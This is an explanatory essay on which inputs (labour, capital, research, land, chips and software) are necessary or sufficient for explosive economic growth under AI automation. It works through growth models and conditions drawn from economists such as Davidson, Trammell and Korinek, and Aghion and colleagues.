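# Which inputs are necessary or sufficient for explosive economic growth

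## What explosive growth is, and what makes an input necessary or sufficient

Explosive economic growth is growth in output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the present pace of the world economy. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast. Some economists take the possibility seriously because AI might let factories and data centres supply the labour and research that now depend on people and so grow slowly. An input (such as labour, capital, research, energy, computing hardware or land) is necessary if explosive growth could not happen without it, and sufficient if it would be enough to bring explosive growth about.

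Forecasts of growth from AI vary widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI might bring growth of 10–20% a year, though not 300%. Elon Musk predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and possibly triple-digit growth in about five years, in a December 2025 post that the news site ForkLog reproduced. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "probably not". They expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but call 4–5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They accept that growth theory permits explosive growth and that a textbook model can generate it, but they doubt whether a list of assumptions, beginning with fast automation of the whole economy, would all hold at once.

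### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is called gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. The growth rate is the percentage rise in output from one year to the next. Part of that rise comes from extra workers and extra capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Economists call the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose output grows 3% in a year in which labour grows 1% and capital 3%. Workers receive about 60 cents of each dollar that the US economy produces and owners of capital about 40, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* With those weights, labour accounts for 0.6 percentage points of growth and capital for 1.2. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth, which includes better techniques,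 better organisation and anything left unmeasured.

Compound growth is hard to judge intuitively. At 2% a year, output doubles in 35 years; at 30%, it doubles in 2.6. Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the annual growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. Growth of 30% a year would multiply output by 51 over the same period. This calculation doesn't refute any forecast, but it shows that a modest-looking growth rate can imply a very large increase in output.

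Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applied the 30% threshold to gross world product. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, kept the threshold but required output to exceed its highest level in any earlier year by 30%. Otherwise an economy that lost 30% of its output in a disaster and then recovered would count, since the recovery alone is growth of 43%. Double-digit growth has happened many times, as Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, but it was catch-up growth in countries that could import machines and methods already in use elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

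The 30% threshold is arbitrary. Moll's bet against several people who expect fast growth, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), uses a threshold of 15% growth in US GDP per person in one year. But the choice of threshold affects which inputs count as necessary or sufficient. In a simulation described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% when AI does only 30% of economically useful tasks, while growth above 30% requires AI to do roughly 50–70% of them.

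### Three meanings of "explosive"

Some writers call growth explosive when its rate exceeds a threshold, some when its rate keeps rising, and some when it follows an equation with a finite-time singularity, meaning that output reaches infinity at a definite date. Growth can meet one of these definitions without meeting all three.

Acceleration can be very slow. In the data Davidson uses, growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. For most of that time, the world economy was speeding up too slowly for anyone alive to notice. Similarly, if an economy grew at 2% a year and its growth rate rose by a fiftieth of its value every year, it would be growing at 5.4% after fifty years and would take about 137 years to reach 30%.

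Fast growth can be steady. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) works through a case in which machines can do all the work, but the supply of land is fixed and land earns 5% of income. More output allows more investment in machines, which account for the other 95%, so the growth rate g settles where g = (TFP growth) + 0.95g, or TFP growth divided by 0.05. If TFP rises 1% a year, output grows at a steady 20% a year. If it rises 1.5%, output grows at a steady 30%, which meets Davidson's threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also gets US growth of 15% a year by 2030 in its extreme scenario, using a model that cannot produce a singularity.

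A temporary surge can also meet the threshold for explosive growth. If firms automate a great deal of work at once and output triples in four years, the economy grows nearly 32% a year over that period, even if growth then drops back to 2%. Economists call this a level effect, a one-time rise in output that raises the growth rate only while it is taking place.

A singularity requires much more, because output must reach infinity by a finite date. In Trammell and Korinek's case without land, if the machines improve at a constant rate, the growth rate rises without limit but output is still finite at every date. For output to reach infinity, the doubling times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the first doubling takes 20 years and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 40 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states this as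 a theorem with two conditions: infinitely many steps of growth must happen before some date, and the steps must carry the quantity past every finite level. Equations in which output grows in proportion to a power of itself above 1 behave this way, and economists call such growth hyperbolic. David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic curve to gross world product since 10,000 BCE, and Davidson notes that it reaches infinity by 2047. The sensible reading is that the equation must stop describing the world before then.

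In some models, growth accelerates and reaches a singularity under the same condition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models progress in AI software rather than economic output, is one example, with constant growth exactly at the boundary. This result is specific to the model, and the land example shows that it generalises little. An input might be sufficient for a few years of growth above 30% but not for growth that keeps accelerating.

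### How inputs combine

A production function is a rule that gives the output for any quantities of the inputs. A common one is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of TFP. Double K and L together and output doubles, which economists call constant returns to scale. The usual defence is replication: a second factory, identical to the first and with as many workers and machines, ought to make as much. Double K alone and output rises only 32%. The next doubling of K takes twice as many new machines and again brings only 32%. Diminishing returns of this sort are why, in the standard models that Davidson reviews, investment in machines cannot sustain growth by itself.

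Machines are an accumulable input because investing output raises their stock. Land is a fixed factor, which investment cannot increase. Labour has been accumulable at some times and fixed at others. For most of history, on Davidson's account, more output led to more people. After about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more labour. AI that can do a worker's job would restore the link between output and labour, because output could be invested in more AI.

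Whether growth accelerates depends on the returns to scale of the accumulable inputs, taken without the fixed ones. In the economy where machines do all the work and land takes 5% of income, doubling everything that people can build multiplies output by 1.93. That small shortfall from 2 is the whole reason growth there settles at a steady rate.

Unlike physical inputs, ideas can be used by any number of people at once, so economists call them non-rival. A second factory needs its own machines, but it can use the same chemical process as the first. If doubling the physical inputs alone doubles output, doubling ideas as well more than doubles it, so all the inputs together have increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where A is now the stock of ideas and K is everything that people can build. Even if β is only 0.7, doubling both A and K multiplies output by about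 3.2. That doesn't make an explosion inevitable, because doubling A may be very hard. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort.

The last property is how easily one input can replace another, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 10% more expensive relative to another, and producers respond by using about 5% less of it relative to the other, σ is about 0.5. Left and right shoes have a σ near 0, since extra left shoes alone don't make more pairs. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, and those with σ above 1 are substitutes. The formula with exponents 0.4 and 0.6 has a σ of exactly 1.

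An example shows how much this number matters. Land stays fixed and initially receives 5% of income, while all other inputs grow tenfold and then a hundredfold, with no change in technology.

| σ between land and the rest | Output when the rest is 10 times larger | Output when the rest is 100 times larger | Land's share of income at that point | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | nearly 100% | 1 |
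| 0.5 | 6.9 | 17 | 84% | 20 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | 5% | none |
| 2 | 9.3 | 91 | 0.5% | none |

### Necessary and sufficient

An input can be necessary in two senses. The first is that there is no output at all without it, in which case economists call the input essential. The second is that growth cannot stay fast unless the supply of that input grows. Land in the table is essential if σ is 1 or less. If σ is 2, an economy that lost all its land would keep 90% of its initial output. If σ is 1, output can grow forever on a fixed amount of land, so fast growth doesn't require more land even though land is essential. If σ is 0.5, fast growth eventually does require more land. In the standard models, technology is necessary only in the second sense, because an economy whose technology stops improving can keep producing indefinitely, but its output per person stops growing.

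An input can be necessary for lasting growth and still allow explosive growth for a decade, or most of one. With σ at 0.5, for example, output can rise almost sevenfold by the time the other inputs have grown tenfold, and a sevenfold rise takes about seven years at 30% annual growth.

An input is sufficient on its own if increasing it while holding the others fixed produces explosive growth. Capital is sufficient if machines can do everything workers do. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, output is the sum of what machines and people produce. If each machine produces output worth its own cost every year, people invest 35% of output, and 5% of machines wear out annually, then the stock of machines grows 30% a year and output soon grows almost as fast. This result depends entirely on what the machines can do, because the same investment in today's machines, which need operators, would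 run into diminishing returns.

Inputs are jointly sufficient for explosive growth when together they produce it but none does alone. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which firms automate more tasks as data accumulates. Growth stays finite if only data or only capital accumulates. When both accumulate, each increases the other and output becomes unbounded in finite time, so the explosion in that model can't be attributed to just one of them.

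### Which input binds

An input can be necessary without being the binding constraint, which is the input for which one more unit would raise output most for its cost at a given time. A steelworks cannot run without air, for example, but air is not scarce. Prices help to identify the binding constraint. In a competitive market, an input's price roughly equals the value its last unit adds to output, so its share of total spending (its cost share) indicates how strongly output responds to it. If labour's cost share is 60% and land's is 5%, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, while 1% more land raises it by about 0.05%.

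The share leaves out the cost of supplying another unit. For inputs that people can make, a price that stays well above that cost is a better sign of scarcity, as with computer chips when factories cannot keep up with orders. Land has no production cost to compare with its price, so its scarcity appears as rising rents and a rising share.

Trammell and Korinek apply this reasoning to natural resources. They argue that a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future because natural resources' share of income is below 5% and not appreciably rising. That seems right for the present economy, but the current share is weaker evidence about an economy many times larger, because shares change as other inputs become abundant. In the table, with σ at 0.5, land's share starts at 5% and rises to 84%.

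According to Korinek and colleagues, a task's share of spending equals its original share multiplied by (its unit cost relative to the general price level) raised to the power 1 − σ. They set σ at 0.5. If AI cuts the relative cost of a task that takes 10% of spending to a hundredth, the task's share falls to 1%, and spending shifts to tasks AI has not made cheap. When σ is below 1, a task that improves slowly limits total output, and economists call it a weak link. If σ were above 1, spending would shift towards the cheapened tasks, and the slow ones would matter less. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so we cannot tell from today's cost shares which input would limit output once machines do most of the work.

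## Growth theory: when capital and machine labour can grow without limit

Economists usually start from the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956. It combines the production function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where α is capital's share of income, with a rule for how capital grows. People invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, so

growth rate of capital = s × (Y/K) − δ

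Suppose capital is worth 2.5 years of output, so Y/K is 0.4. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital grows 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3% a year. With α at 0.4 and no change in labour or technology, output grows only 0.4 × 3% = 1.2%. Because capital grows faster than output, Y/K falls and growth slows. Growth stops when Y/K reaches 0.25, where all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. By then output is 37% higher than at the start. If people invested 40% of output instead, output would level off at about 2.2 times its starting level. Capital alone is therefore not sufficient for explosive growth while labour is fixed.

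In Solow's model, lasting growth in output per worker comes from technology. If technology, A, grows at a rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1 − α), because some of the extra output becomes extra capital. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this formula to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, following an earlier model by Joseph Zeira. In that model, capital replaces labour in each task that is automated, so α rises as automation spreads. With technology improving 1.2% a year, output per worker grows 2% a year when α is 0.4, 6% when it is 0.8 and 30% when it is 0.96.

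These are long-run rates, and growth takes longer to reach them as α approaches 1. If α jumped to 0.96 in the economy above, with Y/K still at 0.4, growth would start at about 4% and take about a century to reach 15%. With the same starting values and TFP growth of 1.5%, the earlier example in which land earns 5% of income would take about 80 years to reach 15%, half its long-run rate. A high α brings explosive growth within a few decades only if capital also becomes much more productive.

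### How AI enters the production function

Some economists treat AI as capital that does labour's tasks, so they must specify which tasks it can do and when. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity frontier that rises exponentially, and a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour on those tasks. If human work has a maximum complexity, the frontier passes it on a definite date and all tasks are automated; otherwise, there are always some tasks that can't yet be automated.

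In their model, labour can stop being scarce before machines can do every task. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of tasks. There are then enough people to cover the remaining tasks, and one more machine adds as much output as one more worker. But automation must keep ahead of investment, because labour becomes scarce again if machines accumulate while only people can do the remaining tasks.

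Another approach is to count AI systems as workers, so L is the number of people plus the number of machine workers. This assumes a machine worker can replace a person in any job, and that both need ordinary capital such as buildings and tools. Growth then depends on what a machine worker costs.

The number of machine workers can in turn be written as computing hardware multiplied by software efficiency. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, at about 10^15 computations a second, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. Software that needed half as much computation would double that number on the same chips. Multiplying hardware by software assumes that better software can be copied to every chip at no cost, so doubling both quadruples the work done. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine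 Intelligence* instead treats software as capital that has to be bought for each job, like training for a worker, so doubling both only doubles the work.

### When machines do all the work

In the simplest case of full automation, described earlier, output is A × (K + L), which approaches A × K as machines accumulate. Y/K then stays at A instead of falling, and

growth rate of output = s × A − δ

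Growth is steady, and its rate depends on saving and on how productive capital is. In the economy above, with A at 0.4, growth is still 3% a year, but with full automation it no longer fades.

Reaching 30% growth requires far more investment or far more productive capital. At the present productivity of capital, people would have to invest (0.30 + 0.05) × 2.5 = 87.5% of output, leaving 12.5% for consumption. If they kept investing 20%, each unit of capital would have to produce 1.75 units of output a year instead of 0.4, more than four times as much. Capital would then produce output equal to its own value in about seven months, instead of the two and a half years it takes today.

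Korinek and Suh's simulations reach steady growth of 18% a year after full automation. They set A at 0.5 and depreciation at 10%, and let households choose how much to save. Growth settles at (A − ρ − δ)/η, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (4%) and η is how strongly they prefer even consumption over time (2). These values imply that households save 56% of output. If they saved 20%, investment would only just cover depreciation and growth would fade to zero.

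Such a high saving rate isn't absurd when capital earns 40% a year after depreciation, as it does in that simulation, but theory doesn't guarantee it. Trammell and Korinek note that higher interest rates can raise or lower saving. Automation would shift income towards owners of capital, who currently save more than people living on wages. But in some models, retired people own most of the capital and want to spend it.

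Growth also depends on which goods machines can make. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human help, but consumer goods still need labour, with a σ of exactly 1. If the stock of machines grows 30% a year and capital's exponent in consumer goods is 0.4, consumption grows only 12% a year.

### How cheap machine labour has to be

Capital could become four times as productive if machine workers were cheap enough. Trammell and Korinek show that firms start building machine workers once ordinary capital per worker exceeds α/(1 − α) times the cost of one. Capital per worker rises as an economy grows, so machines that could do all work would eventually be worth building even if they never became cheaper.

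Erdil and Besiroglu put US capital at $70 trillion and the US labour force at 165 million, or about $420,000 of capital per worker. With α at 0.4, a machine that could do any worker's job would be worth building if it cost less than about $640,000. Explosive growth requires a much lower cost. The table applies Trammell and Korinek's production function to these figures, with constant technology, 5% depreciation and capital initially worth 2.5 years of output.

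| Cost of a machine that does one worker's job | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Long-run growth if people invest 20% of output | Long-run growth if they invest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $640,000 | $0.16 | none | 1% |
| $100,000 | $0.49 | 5% | 14% |
| $50,000 | $0.74 | 10% | 24% |
| $12,000 | $1.73 | 30% | 64% |

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar figure with slightly different assumptions. In their model, which has no technical progress and negligible depreciation, growth exceeds 30% if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. If that share is 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that hardware matching the brain's 10^15 computations a second costs about that much.

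The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If matching a person took ten times as much computation, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible, the formula would require all output to be invested. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000, and if every machine worker needed one, the required investment rate would be 83%. The argument is therefore much stronger for work done on a computer than for work that needs a body. They also say that because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, with depreciation of around 30% a year, the investment rate would have to double to 40%. However, they expect hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years, and better software could reduce the cost further.

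In Hanson's model, explosive growth comes from falling computer prices. He gives labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. Technology improves 1% a year, the population grows 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. While machines cannot replace people, output grows at

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

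Once they can, labour's exponent is added to that of computers, and growth becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

If computer prices were constant, the second calculation would also give 4.3%, so the price decline accounts for the whole acceleration. For 30% growth, prices would have to halve about every three years. Growth could still be explosive here if some work remained purely human. If the jobs people kept had an exponent of 0.05, output would still grow 31% a year.

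Hanson calls his parameters conservative, and they are in one respect, since doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. His assumptions about investment are more generous. He assumes that nothing wears out, new machines are available instantly, and saving always covers the investment needed. With the logarithmic preferences he gives as an example and a discount rate of 5%, growth of 45% would require an interest rate of about 50%, and about 70% of output would go into new capital. How fast factories could physically build the machines is a separate question.

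### When capital also becomes more productive

Growth in a fully automated economy accelerates if A rises. Aghion and colleagues give the growth rate as g + s × A − δ, where g is the rate at which A improves. In the economy with A at 0.4, 20% of output invested and 5% depreciation, growth starts at 6% and reaches 30% after 46 years if A improves 3% a year. If A improves 10% a year, growth starts at 13% and reaches 30% in about 11 years. Trammell and Korinek show that people would not normally cut their saving fast enough to stop the acceleration, unless their willingness to postpone consumption shrinks towards zero as they get richer.

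Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, shows that growth can become explosive gradually. In his model, computers and software keep improving and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them and labour is above 1, so producers use more and more of them. Capital's share of income approaches 100% and output becomes proportional to capital. With σ at 1.25, constant labour and capital improving 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. With σ at 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and with σ below 1, growth in output per person falls to zero.

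Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in US data, defining the singularity as growth above 20% a year. Neither productivity growth nor the ratio of capital to output was rising. He found no sign that hidden improvements in computing were raising productivity in other industries. Estimates of σ between capital and labour were too close to 1 to be conclusive. Two tests were weakly positive: capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and information technology was a growing part of the capital stock. But extending those trends put the singularity around 2100 or later. Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 leave his conclusions unchanged.

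These tests are good evidence that the gradual process had not gone far, but weaker evidence against a sudden change, because extrapolating capital's share in a straight line assumes that machines will keep replacing labour at the recent pace. Trammell and Korinek add that if AI automated research first, there would be little warning in economic data.

*Data-Driven Automation* models an economy in which data and capital together produce a finite-time singularity. Machines improve as a result of production, whereas in Nordhaus's model capital improves at a rate set from outside. Performing a task generates data, which makes machines better at that task and, through spillovers, at related ones. If the capital stock is fixed, automation is very slow, with the share of tasks left to people shrinking only as a power of elapsed time. If capital accumulates too, the singularity occurs even when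 each extra piece of data helps much less than the last. Unlike in Nordhaus's model, σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, can be below 1, because machines eventually take over nearly all tasks.

The theorem doesn't establish when the singularity occurs, which depends heavily on how strongly data raises productivity. Suppose a fully automated economy has the starting values used above, and a 1% rise in output brings enough data to raise capital's productivity by 0.5%. Growth then starts at 6% and reaches 30% in about 14 years. If productivity rises by only 0.1%, growth starts at 3.3% and takes nearly 150 years to reach 30%. Both economies have a finite-time singularity, but only the first would have explosive growth within a few decades.

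### The knife-edge objection

Steady growth from capital alone requires an exponent of exactly 1 on the accumulable inputs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that this is a knife edge. If the exponent is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, and if it is slightly above 1, growth accelerates without limit. The essay argues that explosive growth in such models follows trivially from the assumed exponent.

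Two of the models above show how sensitive long-run results can be to their assumptions. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed factor such as minerals a 10% share of income and hold technology constant, growth eventually stops. In a version of Hanson's model where technology improves with production experience, reducing the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer has a steady growth rate. Nobody can measure these exponents that precisely, so the models are a poor guide to growth over centuries.

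Over a decade, the exact exponent matters much less. An economy that invests 20% of its output, with 5% depreciation and constant technology, might have machines productive enough for capital to grow 30% a year at first. If the exponent is 0.95 instead of 1, output growth starts at 28.5% and is still about 25% after output has risen tenfold. With an exponent of 0.9, growth falls from 27% to 20% over the same rise.

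Erdil and Besiroglu also have a reply that doesn't depend on the time span. If AI does research as well as production, technology can be accumulated too, and growth accelerates whenever the exponent on physical inputs plus the returns to research exceeds 1. Returns to research are the percentage rise in the level of technology from a sustained 1% rise in research effort. They take a value of 0.32 from US data, so growth accelerates across a wide range of exponents, anything above 0.68, rather than only at one exact value.

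The Foundation for American Innovation expects returns to research to fall from 0.32 towards zero without a major breakthrough. It also argues that increasing returns in one industry need not hold for the whole economy. A pizzeria might keep improving its methods, but its customers eventually want something else, and better ways to make pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. The reply from increasing returns therefore depends on the strength of the evidence about returns to research. If those returns fell to 0.1, the exponent on physical inputs would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate.

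## Growth theory: when automated research speeds itself up

Returns to research come from an equation for how people produce new ideas. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995, and most economists who study AI and growth still start from it:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount added to it each year, and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their progress. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if they make new ones harder, for instance because researchers found the easy ideas first.

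### Why growth has depended on the number of researchers

Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, growth slows as technology advances unless research effort rises. The two effects cancel, and growth stays constant, when

growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of research effort, where r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

This r is the returns to research. With r at 0.32, the value used earlier for the US economy, research effort has to grow 3.1% a year for technology to grow 1% a year. Once technology has doubled, keeping up that growth rate takes almost nine times as much research effort.

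If the number of researchers stops rising, growth fades. Suppose technology is growing 1% a year and researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), so φ is about −2.1. If their number stays fixed, growth falls to 0.5% after 32 years and keeps falling. Doubling the number of researchers once would double growth at first, but technology would eventually be only 25% higher than otherwise (a level effect).

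The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as a larger share of people go into research, but not forever. In this model, long-run growth therefore depends on population growth. Since extra output no longer leads to a larger population, growth doesn't speed itself up.

### Replacing researchers with machines

Aghion and colleagues divide research into tasks, such as running experiments, solving equations and sequencing genomes, and let machines do some of them. The effect of this automation depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

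With σ below 1, automating a fixed share of tasks doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Suppose machines take over half of all research tasks, σ is 0.5, and machines are plentiful. Researchers can then concentrate on the other half, and research effort rises fourfold. With r at 0.32, technology ends up 56% higher than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to its original value.

Continuing automation can sustain technological growth without population growth. If machines take over 5% of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Research effort then grows about 10% a year and technology 3.2%. This growth is steady rather than explosive, and it requires the work that machines supply to grow by more than 10% a year, because otherwise machines become the scarce input.

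If σ is above 1, researchers are not a necessary input, and accumulating machines would be enough for explosive growth even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to regard σ below 1 as the natural case.

With σ at exactly 1, growth can accelerate while people still do some of the research. Let f be research's automation share, the fraction of its tasks that machines do, and suppose the stock of machines rises by 1%. Research effort then rises by f%, and technology eventually rises by f × r%. As in Solow's model, output rises by that amount divided by 1 − α, or f × r ÷ (1 − α)%, where α is capital's share of income. The stock of machines rises in proportion to output. Growth accelerates if this second rise in the stock of machines is larger than the first:

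f × r ÷ (1 − α) > 1

This is the condition of Aghion and colleagues, written in terms of r. If machines do all research, it becomes Erdil and Besiroglu's rule that capital's exponent and the returns to research must add up to more than 1. Charles Jones, Aghion's co-author, has since noted in the margin of their paper that the last step of the published proof is wrong. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced another, so the condition still holds.

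Whether the condition holds depends heavily on r. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and φ is 0.5. If λ is 1, r is 2 and the left side of the condition is also 2, so growth accelerates. If r is 0.32 with the same amount of automation, the left side is only 0.32 and the condition fails.

Automating research alone isn't sufficient at that value of r. If labour still receives 60% of income, the left side is 0.53 even when machines do all research. Machines would also have to take over 47% of the production tasks that people do, which would reduce labour's share of income to 32%.

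Aghion and colleagues raise two objections that apply even if machines are very good researchers. The first is that ideas may still get harder to find. AI might avoid one cause of this, which is that people have to learn more and more before they can contribute to a field. But if researchers have already found the best ideas, AI "would not change what is in the pond". In the equation, AI may raise R enormously without raising φ.

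The other objection is that automating research could remove the incentive to innovate. Suppose each invention replaces the last and requires one step that machines can do and then one that needs people. If machines do their step almost instantly, a new invention becomes obsolete almost as soon as it appears. Companies then earn nothing from paying people to do the second step, and innovation tapers off. This argument assumes that some research still needs people and that companies fund it for profit, so full automation or public funding would weaken the argument.

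### Feedback through software, chips and output

Aghion, Jones and Jones treat technology as a single quantity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that affect one another. Software research lets AI do more work with the same computation, and hardware research provides more computation per dollar. General research improves technology in the rest of the economy. Each sector has its own version of the idea equation, with its own returns to research.

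AI can do some of the tasks in each of the three research sectors and in the production of goods. Total AI labour is the amount invested in chips multiplied by computation per dollar and by software efficiency.

This creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI improves software and hardware, which increases the amount of AI labour available for more research. In the economic loop, AI raises output, which pays for more chips. Growth accelerates if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns:

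fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

Each f is a sector's automation share and each r is its returns to research. The subscripts stand for goods production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). Labour's share of income before AI takes over any tasks is 1 − α.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1%:

- **Goods production (fY).** The labour available for producing goods rises by fY%. Once the economy has built the extra buildings and equipment to go with it, output rises by fY% as well, and so does investment in chips.
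- **Software research (fS·rS).** Research effort rises by fS%, and software efficiency by fS·rS%.
- **Hardware research (fH·rH).** Computation per dollar rises by fH·rH%.
- **General research (fA·rA/(1−α)).** General technology rises by fA·rA%. Output again rises by that amount divided by 1 − α, and investment in chips rises in proportion.

The sum of these is the further rise in AI labour caused by the original 1% rise. If it is above 1%, each round of increases is larger than the last. Without the software and hardware terms, this condition is the same as Aghion and colleagues' condition.

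Based on statistical estimates, Davidson and colleagues take values of about 1 for rS, 5 for rH and 0.32 for rA. They set the labour share at 0.6. The table uses these values to test each sector alone.

| Sector that AI automates | Left side of the condition with full automation | Automation share needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods production | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
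| General research | 0.53 | cannot reach 1 |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 13% |

Fully automating goods production only reaches the threshold, where growth is steady, as in the economy where machines do all the work and technology is constant. Fully automating software research also only reaches the threshold, so on these values it isn't sufficient for accelerating growth without some help from another sector. Fully automating general research isn't sufficient either. Automating hardware research is sufficient once AI does more than 20% of it.

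If AI automates all four sectors equally, it needs to do only just over 13% of tasks. Hardware accounts for two-thirds of that result. The required share would be 28% if rH were 1 instead of 5, and 65% if AI automated no software or hardware research. The low threshold therefore depends mainly on chips continuing to improve as readily as in the past.

### How soon growth would become explosive

Davidson and colleagues also simulate the model, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In their main example, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in the other three sectors, and a finite-time singularity follows in about six years. The table compares this with equal automation across all four sectors.

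| Automation | Left side of the condition | Time until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |

One sentence in the paper swaps the last two times, but more automation has to bring the singularity forward.

The first row has the earliest singularity even though the last row has the higher total. The condition determines whether growth accelerates, not when. The first row's singularity probably comes sooner because software can improve within months, whereas feedback through output requires people to invest and build first.

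The initial growth rate also affects when a singularity occurs. Aghion and colleagues show this with a simple equation in which technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^e, with e above 0. The singularity occurs after 1 ÷ (e × the initial growth rate) years. With e at 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, that takes 100 years, and growth doesn't pass 30% until year 93. With initial growth of 50% a year, it takes four years. AI software and hardware are already improving very quickly, so a model calibrated to them can produce a singularity so soon.

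The six-year result also depends on how productive software research is. With 5% automation elsewhere, the other sectors contribute 0.33 to the left side of the condition, including 0.25 from hardware. Software research must supply the rest, so rS has to be above 0.67. If rS were 0.6, AI would have to do more than 6% of the tasks elsewhere, even with software research fully automated.

The simulations also assume heavy investment, with implied rates of 41% and 25% of output, compared with 20% in most of the examples above. Lower investment would delay the singularity but wouldn't change the condition for it, which doesn't depend on the investment rate.

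A more important assumption is that σ is exactly 1 in the baseline. Research effort can then grow without limit as AI labour increases, even if AI does only a small share of tasks. If AI does 13% of research tasks and AI labour grows a thousandfold, research effort rises by a factor of about 2.5, and a millionfold increase raises it sixfold. With σ at 0.5, no amount of AI labour on those tasks could raise research effort by more than 32%, because people would still have to do the other tasks.

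### When some research tasks hold back the rest

Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. When σ is below 1, automating a fixed share of tasks isn't sufficient, however good AI is at them, so AI has to keep taking over more tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for how much research is possible when AI labour is unlimited but people still have to do some tasks:

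maximum research effort = L ÷ (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is what the researchers could do without AI and f is the automation share. If AI does half the tasks, the maximum is twice L when σ is near 0 and four times L when σ is 0.5. If it does 90%, the maximum is 10 or 100 times L. With σ at 0.5, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink by 29% for the maximum to double, and by another 29% for it to double again. Growth can accelerate only if better technology shrinks that share quickly enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

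The value of σ within research therefore matters a great deal, and it may differ between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three features that determine how much AI can speed up any field, from cancer treatment to software design: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

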